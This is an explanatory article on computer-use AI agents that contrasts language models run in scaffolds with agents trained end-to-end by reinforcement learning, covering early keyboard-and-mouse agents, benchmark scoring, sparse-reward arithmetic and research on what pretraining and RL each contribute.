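# Computer-use agents: language models with scaffolds, and end-to-end reinforcement learning

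## What is a computer-use agent, and what do "scaffold" and "end-to-end" mean?

A computer-use agent is a program that pursues a goal on a computer by repeatedly observing the computer's state and acting through the mouse, keyboard, typed commands or code. A person gives it the goal in ordinary language, such as "submit my travel expenses". XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces test tasks for such programs, lists Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as current examples. All three browse the web, manage files, write and run code, and operate desktop applications.

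Each of these products is built around a large language model, a neural network first trained to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large body of text. Some earlier researchers pursued the same goal without a language model. They gave a much smaller network a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, and trained it on the tasks themselves.

### One small task, step by step

Suppose the instruction is: find the March budget on this computer, rename it "budget-final.xlsx", and email it to Dana.

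A screen-and-mouse agent does this roughly as a person would. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop for a test environment that runs real desktop software inside a virtual machine. Ordinary code takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. It can also send the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen. The model replies with a line of Python such as `click(300, 540)`, the code executes that click, and the file manager opens. Then the code takes a new screenshot and calls the model again. The next replies might be `hotkey('ctrl', 'f')` to open the search box and `write('budget')` to fill it. Later replies might click the right file, press a key to rename it, and take a dozen more actions in the mail program. The loop ends when the model outputs DONE, when it outputs FAIL because the task looks impossible,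 or when the agent reaches a step limit.

Much of the difficulty is in grounding, which means turning a described target ("the Attach button") into screen coordinates or an interface element. An agent with a correct plan still fails if it clicks forty pixels below the button.

A coding agent works through text. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Terminus 2, which gives the model a single tool, a terminal session. At each step the model receives the current terminal output and replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to type, and a marker for whether the task is complete. For the budget task, the first command could be `find ~ -iname "*budget*"`. The terminal prints three file paths, one of them from March. The second command renames that file, and the third sends it, if the machine has a command-line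 mail program set up. These three steps replace perhaps twenty, and the model doesn't need to ground anything in screen coordinates. But the agent gets stuck if Dana's address appears only in a chat window that no command can read.

Many current agents mix the two. When XLANG Lab classified what several models did on its tasks, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its action budget on code, programming interfaces and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on that kind of work and 37% on the graphical interface. Those shares come from one run per model, so they are only a rough guide to each model's style.

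### Policy, rollout, reward

Both versions repeat the same cycle of observation, model call, action and new observation. Reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding its behaviour, has standard names for the parts of this cycle.

The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each possible action given what the agent has observed so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to the final outcome. The reward is a number that scores what happened. For the budget task, a natural reward is 1 if the agent has sent Dana a message with the right file under its new name, and 0 otherwise. RL researchers call such a reward sparse because it comes only once, at the end, and doesn't show which of the twenty clicks went wrong. Designers can also give smaller rewards for partial progress, such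 as renaming the file.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, define the goal of training as the highest possible expected reward, with later rewards discounted. Written out step by step, the quantity to maximise is $J(\theta)$:

$$G(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}, \qquad J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$$

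Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\tau$ is a rollout of $T$ steps, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that a policy with those weights produces that rollout. $G(\tau)$ is the sum of the rollout's rewards, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which depends on the action and the state of the computer, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal is to find the weights whose rollouts collect the most reward on average. With a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end and a discount factor close to 1, $J$ is approximately the success rate. For example, a policy that completes the budget task in three attempts out of ten has a $J$ of about 0.3.

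The rewards depend on the full state of the computer, but the model receives only part of it. A screenshot of the mail program doesn't show the folder behind it, and a terminal shows only what the last commands printed. Xie et al. and Zhang et al. therefore treat computer use as a *partially observable* decision process. An agent that cannot recall earlier screenshots may search for the same file twice.

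There are three common ways to set the weights, and developers of language-model agents generally apply them in this order:

- Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token of very large amounts of text, often with images. Nothing in it is specific to renaming files, though the text contains many manuals and forum answers about renaming files.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further to imitate example outputs or demonstrations, such as a recording of someone doing the budget task correctly.
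- Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks itself and raises the probability of actions that led to reward.

Supervised fine-tuning needs good demonstrations, which Zhang and colleagues point out are hard to obtain in quantity. RL can do without them if there is a reliable way to check the result. A from-scratch agent skips the first stage, so its network starts from random weights.

### The scaffold

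On its own, a language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It can't take a screenshot or press a key. In the example, other software captured the screen, put it into a prompt with the instruction, turned the reply into a click, kept a record of earlier steps, and ended the loop. That software is the scaffold, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that turn its outputs into actions.

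Many sources call it a "harness" instead. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to keep the words apart, with "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that the model works from, and "harness" for the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. Its writers acknowledge that common usage is looser, and that the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, calls everything around the model a harness. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, defines a harness in this broad way too, as prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic. In the broad sense, "scaffold" and "harness" are synonyms. (An *evaluation* harness is something else: a program that runs an agent through a fixed set of test tasks and records the scores.)

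Scaffolds vary widely in how much they contribute. Rodionov separates the backbone, which is the language model itself, from two kinds of code around it. General scaffolding, such as command-line access, a file system and a way to manage a long history, is the same for every task. Environment-specific scaffolding is code that a developer wrote for one family of tasks, such as a controller that restarts a particular kind of game whenever the player loses. A thin scaffold, which Terminus 2 is close to being, contains little more than a loop, a few general tools and context handling. At the other extreme, a developer could write a fixed routine of "search, rename, attach, send" and call the model only to fill in the file name. The routine would then provide most of the competence at the budget task.

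The same weights can therefore produce very different behaviour with different scaffolds. A benchmark result always depends on both the model and the scaffold, even when the results table names only the model.

### Two senses of "end-to-end"

End-to-end training updates the weights of one model based on the outcomes of whole tasks, instead of relying on a programmer to write the intermediate steps by hand. Researchers working on computer use have applied the term in two quite different ways.

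In the older practice, the network starts from random weights, receives the pixels of the screen, and learns which clicks and key presses lead to reward. At first it has no representation of a button, a file, or the meaning of "rename". In the newer practice, developers start from a pretrained language model that can already parse the instruction and produce a plausible command. They have it attempt whole tasks in a working environment and apply RL to the outcomes. Zhang and colleagues call this second practice agentic reinforcement learning, with the language model as a "learnable policy" inside the loop.

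Both kinds of training can maximise the same $J(\theta)$, but they start from different values of $\theta$. The starting point matters because the average in the formula runs over rollouts that the policy itself produces. A network with random weights will practically never find, rename and email the right file by accident, so nearly every rollout earns 0 and there is almost nothing to reinforce.

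So "end-to-end RL failed at computer use" and "end-to-end RL produced today's computer-use agents" can both be true, because the first is about training from random initial weights and the second is about training from pretrained ones. In benchmark descriptions, "end-to-end workflows" are whole jobs from start to finish, and the phrase doesn't refer to training.

### Two questions in place of one

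Disputes about these systems often treat two separate questions as one: whether the network starts from language pretraining, and whether the behaviour on the task comes from code around the model or from training. People have built agents with every combination of answers.

In 2017, Shi and colleagues built an early agent with no pretrained language model for World of Bits, a collection of small web tasks. According to *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023), the agent was a convolutional network (a type designed for images) that clicked at coordinates and pressed keys. It first learned to imitate an average of about 200 human demonstrations and then trained with RL, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018). *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) also combined human demonstrations with RL, for an agent that could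 use only a mouse and keyboard.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes two more examples without a language model, both from a 2025 competition in which programs had to play unfamiliar games. StochasticGoose used a small convolutional network and RL to predict which actions would change the screen. Blind Squirrel built a graph of the game states it had reached, so its method was mostly search code.

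*Agent S* (2024) does the opposite, putting a general-purpose pretrained model (GPT-4o or Claude 3 Sonnet) inside an elaborate scaffold for desktop tasks. AIDE, a scaffold for data-science competitions, similarly uses a model within a search over candidate solutions. Pi and colleagues instead fine-tuned pretrained Qwen3 models on recorded terminal sessions to make their Nemotron-Terminal models, and ran them in the plain Terminus 2 loop.

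| Language pretraining? | Main source of task behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No | Training | Shi and colleagues' World of Bits agent (2017); StochasticGoose (2025) |
| No | Code | Blind Squirrel (2025) |
| Yes | Code around the model | Agent S (2024); GPT-4o in AIDE (2024) |
| Yes | Training, with a thin scaffold | Nemotron-Terminal in Terminus 2 (2026) |
| Yes | Training, including RL, together with a developed scaffold | Claude Code, Claude Cowork, Codex |

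The last row covers today's commercial coding and computer-use assistants. Their developers start from a pretrained model, train it further with RL, and run it in a scaffold. Hugging Face describes Claude Code and Codex as a specific harness on a specific model, "designed and optimized together". For these products, the answer to the second question can only be a proportion, and an outsider can't determine that proportion from the finished assistant.

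### What the benchmarks measure

Five benchmarks supply much of the evidence on both questions, and they define success differently.

OSWorld has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, in applications such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and a mail program. Each task starts from a prepared state, and a script written for that task checks the resulting files or settings, so the agent can reach the right result by any route. Xie and colleagues allowed fractional rewards for partial success, although XLANG Lab later described the scoring as pass or fail.

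OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer jobs, with a median of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. In one of them the agent must file an expense claim from scattered receipts and bank records while new emails arrive. Scoring compares the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task and yields two figures. If $s_i$ is the fraction of credit earned on task $i$ out of $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

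The binary score, which XLANG Lab treats as primary, counts only tasks with full credit. It can be much lower than the partial score. If an agent passed each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints independently with 95% probability, its partial score would be 95 but its binary score only about 25, since $0.95^{27} \approx 0.25$. Real checkpoints depend on one another, so this only illustrates how a few small mistakes can make an agent fail a long task.

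Comparisons on OSWorld 2.0 also need care because set-ups differ. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on an 82-task subset of a later release, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent run shell commands directly, while the official baselines typically use only screen actions.

Terminal-Bench measures how well agents work at the command line. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 each contain 89 tasks, such as compiling software, training models and fixing security faults. Each task comes with an instruction, an isolated container to work in, a test suite and a reference solution. The usual score gives no partial credit. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) explains that in version 2.1, a task counts only if its whole hidden test suite passes.

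*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) measures machine-learning engineering on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best predictive model. It gave agents up to 24 hours per competition and ranked each submission against the human leaderboard. The main score is the percentage of attempts that would have earned a medal. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, and in the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more.

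Unlike the others, ARC-AGI-3 contains no office software and no language. The agent plays small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, without instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes as well as whether it finishes each level. If a representative human needed $h$ actions for a level and the agent needed $a$, the agent earns $(h/a)^2$ of the credit, with a cap on the bonus for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count more than early ones, and reasoning or computation between moves doesn't count against the agent.

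When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark, it ran every model on its official leaderboard with the same short prompt and no added tools. It reasoned that if a model used a scaffold built for these games, the score would reflect the scaffold designers' intelligence as well as the model's. Agents with purpose-built scaffolds went on a separate community leaderboard, where entrants report their own scores.

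## Why did the first keyboard-and-mouse agents fail to learn?

In December 2016, OpenAI released *Universe*, a platform meant to let a single agent learn any task that a person can do on a computer. It offered about a thousand environments, most of them small Flash games, along with some browser tasks and a few large games such as Grand Theft Auto V. In every environment, the agent received the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back mouse and keyboard events, with no access to the internals of the software it was operating.

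Rewards were harder to standardise because ordinary software doesn't provide them. For games that show a score on screen, OpenAI built a separate neural network to read the digits and passed the score to the agent. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward function at release.

Researchers at the time started each agent from scratch and, in OpenAI's words, let it "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". OpenAI hoped that an agent that had practised in enough different environments would build up knowledge of the world and reuse it in the next one. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark (2016) took the effort behind Universe as a sign that the field would now compete over environments and computation "rather than static datasets".

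The first results were mixed. An agent learned a sped-up version of the video game Pong in an hour and scored +17 out of 21, while people playing the same version scored −11. Agents also learned several racing games. On some browser tasks, though, OpenAI found that RL faced difficult exploration problems, meaning the agent rarely did anything that earned a reward. Behavioural cloning, which is supervised training to copy recorded human actions, solved those tasks.

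### Small web pages

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) describe the project behind the browser tasks in full in *World of Bits*. They asked crowdworkers to write questions that someone could answer on a real website, recorded the workers answering them with mouse and keyboard, and saved the web traffic so that an agent could practise offline. They also built MiniWoB, a set of 80 miniature web pages of 160 by 210 pixels. Each page shows an instruction, such as "click the OK button" or "reply to this email", and a small program checks the result. Most pages give a single reward at the end of the task.

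The World of Bits agent saw mainly pixels, plus features that marked any text matching the instruction. People recorded about 200 demonstrations of each task, which took only about ten minutes per task. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers*, a later DeepMind paper by Humphreys and colleagues, puts the total at 17 hours and reports that behavioural cloning alone solved only 5% more tasks than a random policy. After reinforcement learning, the agent could close a dialog box every time, but it scored zero at logging in, using a search engine and booking a flight. People rarely fail at logging in or using the search engine, and they book the flight in most attempts.

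### The arithmetic of a sparse reward

Suppose that a task needs five clicks in a fixed order and pays a reward only after the fifth. If a random click lands on the right target 2% of the time, the chance that a random policy earns the reward in one episode is

$$P = 0.02^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about one episode in 300 million. On a MiniWoB page, 2% of the area is a button of roughly 26 by 26 pixels, so the assumption isn't especially harsh. At ten seconds per episode, one computer would need about a century to reach its first success, and a thousand computers would need about five weeks.

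Until then, the network learns nothing useful. A basic RL method runs $N$ rollouts and estimates which way to move the weights as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (G_i - \bar G)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where $G_i$ is the total reward of rollout $i$, $\bar G$ is the average over all $N$, and the last factor is the direction in weight space that makes rollout $i$ more likely. If every rollout fails, every $G_i$ equals the average and the whole sum is zero. An episode with four correct clicks out of five counts exactly as much as one with none.

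The example's simplifications make success look harder in some ways and easier in others. If the agent may click the five targets in any order, its chance of success rises 120-fold, to about one in 2.6 million. Harmless misses also help, because the agent can try again, but a stray click on "Submit" immediately ends many episodes. Typing makes success much less likely, since random letter keys have only about a one in 12 million chance of spelling a given five-letter name. The example also leaves out rewards for partial progress.

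Rewards can be much harder to reach by chance on real pages than in the example. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues used a copy of the Alaska Airlines flight-search form, which has more than 200 page elements and takes at least 11 actions to fill in. They estimated that a random agent's chance of earning any positive reward was below $10^{-20}$, even though the form gave partial credit once the agent had filled in all the required fields. An agent that started with better guesses would have a much better chance.

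### Repairing exploration

Liu and colleagues used demonstrations to narrow the search. From a recording of someone forwarding an email, their program extracts a "workflow": click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box, click "Send". The workflow limits the kind of action allowed at each step but doesn't specify which email or address to use, so the agent picks at random among the allowed actions. In a five-step task with four allowed actions at each step, the agent would succeed about once in a thousand episodes.

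Each demonstration is consistent with many workflows, some too specific ("click the element near the word Bob") and some too loose ("click any block on the page"). A simple policy learns by RL which workflows tend to earn reward. The program stores the successful episodes, and a second, more capable network trains on them and on its own attempts. This network can perform well even when the workflows are poor. On an email task, it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 3% for the workflows alone.

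The method needed only 3 to 10 demonstrations per task. Liu and colleagues also trained the same network on ten demonstrations by cloning followed by RL. It reached 43% on the email task and 0% on a harder checkbox task, where training with workflows reached 84%. The cloned agent tended to press "Submit" too early, probably because that click appeared in every demonstration while the right checkboxes kept changing. On several of the hardest tasks, training with workflows on ten demonstrations worked better than cloning with a thousand.

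The agent had other help. It chose page elements from the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal list of what is on the page, so it never had to aim a cursor. It could type only strings copied from the instruction. Liu and colleagues left out half of MiniWoB's 80 tasks because they required actions the agent did not have.

In *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019), Gur and colleagues trained an RL agent without human demonstrations, using smaller, automatically generated instructions, and it reached 100% success on several difficult tasks. Researchers could therefore fix exploration on a given small page, but they had to engineer the training for it.

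### Repairing it with data

Humphreys and colleagues returned to the simple 2017 method and collected far more data. Seventy-seven people recorded over 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks from MiniWoB++, the extended suite from Liu and colleagues. The recordings took about 6,300 hours, or about 60 hours per task. The network started from random weights and trained on behavioral cloning and RL at the same time, with equal weight on each.

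The agent matched human performance on average across the whole suite. The table gives mean scores on a few tasks, where 1.00 means success every time. Humphreys and colleagues estimated some of the older scores from published graphs.

| Task | Humans | World of Bits agent (2017) | Workflow-guided (2018) | DeepMind, cloning only (2022) | DeepMind, cloning and RL (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
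| Close a dialog box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Click a named button | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Use a search engine | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Log in | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Delete a file in a terminal | 0.88 | 0.00 | not reported | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Removing either RL or the demonstrations made the agent much worse. Without RL, it could still close dialog boxes but scored zero at logging in and booking flights, even with the full set of demonstrations. A likely reason is that small copying errors add up over a task. A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task only 12% of the time. RL can correct such errors once the agent sometimes succeeds. Adding a thousandth of the demonstration data (about six hours) to RL gave no significant gain over RL alone, but scores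 kept rising with more data, up to the full dataset. Humphreys and colleagues could do only one training run per condition, so small differences between conditions mean little, but these gaps are large.

### Why success on small pages did not carry over

The agent that matched people on 104 web tasks was not close to being a useful assistant, largely because the tasks were so simple. *WebShop* (2022), a later benchmark built around online shopping, criticises MiniWoB for lacking the long-range decisions that shopping requires, where the agent must search, compare and backtrack over several pages. A MiniWoB page also has only about 10 to 50 elements, while the airline form had more than 200.

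The DeepMind agent also depended on the DOM's tidy structure. When Humphreys and colleagues removed the DOM and left only the pixels, performance fell by 75%. MiniWoB's DOM represents even drawings of shapes as clean text, and they point out that this would not be true of computer use in general. The environment also supplied the strings to enter in each form, so the agent usually chose text instead of composing it.

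The network started training with no knowledge of what any word meant. It had separate entries for 370 words, and a fixed formula assigned every other word to one of 1,000 shared slots. It had to learn the meaning of words like "refund" and "attachment" from clicks and rewards on the training pages, and a new website would contain hundreds of labels that had not appeared there.

Some learning transferred between tasks. One agent trained on all 104 tasks needed less practice on each than agents trained on a single task, and Humphreys and colleagues argue that it can't have memorised its answers, since flight booking alone has over 1.9 billion variants. But all these tasks had demonstrations and a reward program, which real websites lack. To add an expense system, a company would have needed to record more demonstrations, write a reward program and train the agent again. Racing games and Pong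 were even less relevant to real websites, since learning to steer a car from the game's score doesn't teach an agent to read a form.

### A language model on the same pages

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, tested OpenAI's existing language models, mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on MiniWoB++ without updating any weights. They put two or three worked examples into the prompt, whereas the DeepMind agent had trained on about 23,000 demonstrations per task.

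Kim and colleagues' scaffold prompts the model to write a plan, then to find problems with it and write a better one. For each step, the model proposes an action, revises it to fit the current page's HTML, and rewrites it if the format is wrong. When they removed the format check, success on the simpler tasks fell by 60%.

Over 55 tasks, the language-model agent beat the best earlier supervised results by 37 percentage points, the best RL results by 27, and the best results from combining the two methods by less than one. The DeepMind agent still scored higher in its standard form, with the supplied strings. Without them, it scored 6% lower than the language model. Kim and colleagues consider this second comparison fairer because their agent had to write its own text.

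The comparison somewhat overstates the language model's ability. Kim and colleagues excluded some common tasks because the HTML was too long for the prompt, and the agent did poorly at counting shapes, tic-tac-toe and tasks that needed long plans. MiniWoB had also been public for years, so the models may have seen its pages during pretraining. Pretraining alone wasn't enough here, since the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained further to follow instructions, struggled with the same prompts. Even so, no earlier agent had performed nearly this well from three examples.

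### Reward, size, computation or knowledge?

The early agents may have failed because of sparse rewards, small networks, too little computation or missing knowledge. The experiments isolate some of these possible causes better than others.

Sparse reward was one cause. When Liu and colleagues changed only how the agent explored, keeping the same network and ten demonstrations, its success rate on the email task rose from 43% to 99%.

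In *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* (2022), Gur, Nachum and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 12,000 MiniWoB demonstrations. A network with 800 million parameters succeeded 46.4% of the time with language pretraining and 18.1% without it. A large network was therefore not enough by itself, and the 28-point gap is the most direct evidence here that the first agents lacked knowledge from text. Karpathy later drew a similar lesson from his own work on Universe, telling Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that it had come "way too early".

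But this was supervised training, so it doesn't show how a larger network would have done with RL from scratch. Better imitation also doesn't always mean better understanding. *Navigating WebAI* (2024) reports that earlier models on this benchmark tended to memorise the target elements without learning the structure of the page.

Computation is the hardest of the four to rule out. Pretraining uses a great deal of it, so the pretrained network in Gur and colleagues' comparison had the benefit of more computation as well as more knowledge. None of these experiments gave an agent trained from scratch an equal amount of computation for RL. The five-click example suggests that this might not have helped much. Each further click, at a 2% chance of success, makes the first success 50 times rarer, so a thousand times more computation would make up for fewer than two extra clicks.

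## What does a pretrained language model give an agent?

A pretrained language model raises an agent's chance of success at every click, whereas extra computation only allows more attempts. Several abilities contribute to this, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

### What pretraining supplies

Much of what a pretrained language model gives an agent is knowledge of how software and websites work. To predict the next word of a manual, a forum answer or a page of HTML, the model has to learn regularities, for example that a login form has a password field or that a file name follows "Save as". An agent can reuse these regularities on a page it has never seen. Gur, Nachum and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this and measured a 28-point gain from pretraining.

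A pretrained model can also treat an instruction as a goal, without having to learn each word from clicks and rewards as the DeepMind agent did. In ordinary text, what follows a request usually answers it or carries it out, so next-token prediction teaches the model to connect the word "rename" with the act of renaming. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions strengthens that connection.

*PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested what a language model adds to an agent that otherwise learns from scratch. It builds on UniZero, which trains a world model (a network that predicts the results of actions) and uses it to search several moves ahead. PriorZero adds a language model that rates the available actions at the start of each search. On 18 levels of a grid world with commands such as "go to red ball 1", the average score rose only from 0.79 to 0.82. But on one level where the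 agent had to break the goal into parts, UniZero learned nothing useful and PriorZero scored 0.96.

The language model's ratings also make the agent likely to try sensible actions first. Zork1, a text adventure, offers more than 50 actions at each step. Early in training, PriorZero concentrated its search on fewer actions than UniZero did, and it improved faster. In one recorded case, the agent kept walking north into a closet and back out. The world model still favoured north, but the language model put most of its probability on west, towards the hallway, and combining the two directed the search west.

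Reasoning in text before acting helps because each token a model writes becomes part of its input. Writing a few sentences of analysis gives the model more computation before it commits to an action, and it can then base the action on a written diagnosis. PriorZero prompts the model to describe the situation neutrally before choosing an action, so that it doesn't simply justify one it has already picked. When Xiong and colleagues removed this step, training broke down numerically within a few iterations. They ran that variant only once, and the result shows that written reasoning stabilised this training method, but not how much it improves the model's choices.

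Finally, a pretrained model can learn from its context, the text it currently has as input. Examples, error messages and search results all change its next output without changing its weights. The agent that Kim and colleagues built from two or three worked examples depended on this, as does any task in which one step supplies the input for the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and asked it questions like "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", where the second search depends on the result of the first. Before any RL on the task, the model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts, although it may have answered some from memory.

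The language models in both of these experiments had already been through instruction tuning, so not all of the credit belongs to pretraining.

### The five clicks again

Suppose that these abilities together give the agent a 60% chance of making each of the five clicks correctly, compared with 2% for the random policy. Its chance of earning the reward in one episode is

$$P = 0.6^5 \approx 0.078$$

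On average the first reward arrives after about 13 episodes. The random policy needed about 300 million.

The reward also carries more information. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, then learning whether one episode succeeded gives, on average,

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. This is largest, at 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. For the pretrained policy, $H(0.078)$ is about 0.4 bits. For the random policy, it is about $10^{-7}$ bits, since the answer is almost certain to be "failed". The random policy would need about four million episodes to obtain as much information as the pretrained one gets from a single episode.

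This difference determines whether RL can start. Developers often sample eight rollouts of the same task and compare their rewards, which gives no training signal if all eight fail. About 48% of these groups contain at least one success when the agent starts from a pretrained model, compared with about one in 40 million when it clicks at random.

The 60% is an assumption, and real clicks are not independent. The advantage also shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. At 60% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. A 50-step task needs about 95% per step to reach the same 7.8% success rate as the five-click task.

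### Coverage and the cost of RL

Coverage is how much probability a model gives to good solutions before RL begins. In the example, it is the 7.8%.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how coverage limits later training. Their learner has access to a base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, draws sample responses, and has some of them scored. It tries to get close to $\pi^*$, the policy with the highest reward after a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The number of samples it must draw, $T_{\text{comp}}$, satisfies

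$$T_{\text{comp}} \gtrsim \min\left\{ C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta} \right\}, \qquad C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest factor by which the best policy makes any response more likely than the base model does. When the penalty is weak, the exponential term is enormous and $C_{\text{cov}}$ sets the bound. If the best policy nearly always makes the five correct clicks, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 13 with the prior and about 300 million without it, the same figures as the waiting times above.

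This is a bound on computation. Foster and colleagues note that an algorithm that deliberately seeks informative responses can need only a modest number of scored responses even when coverage is poor, but it still needs an enormous amount of computation to find them. Simpler algorithms, which sample from the current policy and wait for a success, can also need many more scored responses when coverage is poor. This is a serious problem for a computer-use agent, because each scored response is a whole rollout on a running machine.

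The proof covers a simplified family of models, in which training reweights the base model's probabilities using a fixed set of features, roughly like training only the last layer of a network. It also covers single responses to a prompt, not interaction with a computer that reacts after every action. Under further assumptions, the work required of a learner that explores step by step can depend on coverage of each step instead of the whole sequence. In the five-click task, the random policy's factor would fall from 300 million for the whole sequence to 50 for each click. Part of that analysis assumes that the learner can return to earlier states. This is easy with text, but on a computer it would require something like a saved virtual machine.

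Why should predicting text produce good coverage in the first place? Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of how badly a trained model $\hat\pi$ misses the responses in its training distribution $\pi$:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N \right]$$

This is the share of responses to which the model gives a probability at least $N$ times too low, so a lower value is better. They prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to work, where the model draws $N$ responses and the best one is kept. For RL, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

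Their main theorem is that next-token training lowers $\text{Cov}_N$ as the amount of text grows, with a bound that doesn't depend explicitly on response length. This happens because training scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gives each example. A model that makes an example $N$ times too unlikely loses about $\log N$ on it, so a model that does this on many examples can't be the best fit to the text.

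The theorem assumes that the model family can represent the training distribution and that training finds the best fit. The result helps on a task only if the training text also contains successful solutions to that task with reasonable probability. The web has a vast number of shell commands and explanations of menus but few records of which pixel someone clicked, so coverage is probably much better for terminal work than for grounding. A better text predictor also doesn't always have better coverage. In a graph-reasoning experiment, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that coverage sometimes worsened while the overall fit kept improving.

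### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

If RL can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, it might improve reliability without adding anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ at each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.01$ per attempt, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@256 is 92%. Training that raised $p$ to 0.9 would increase pass@1 to 90%, but pass@256 only to about 100%. If the RL-trained model solved a problem that the pretrained model never solved, even at large $k$, that would suggest a new ability.

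Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the starting models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9% with 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

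Lucky guesses could inflate the starting models' scores at large $k$, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On one benchmark, the starting model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23. Programming problems, where a guess almost never passes every test, showed the same pattern. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one did better than its starting model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL, or RL with many rounds of interaction, would change the result.

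A smaller practical test gave a similar result. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a starting model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result.

One objection is that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that a model which solves a problem once in eight training attempts probably already has a pass@256 close to 100% on it. Further training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, which can make it fail other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2%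 to 70.6%.

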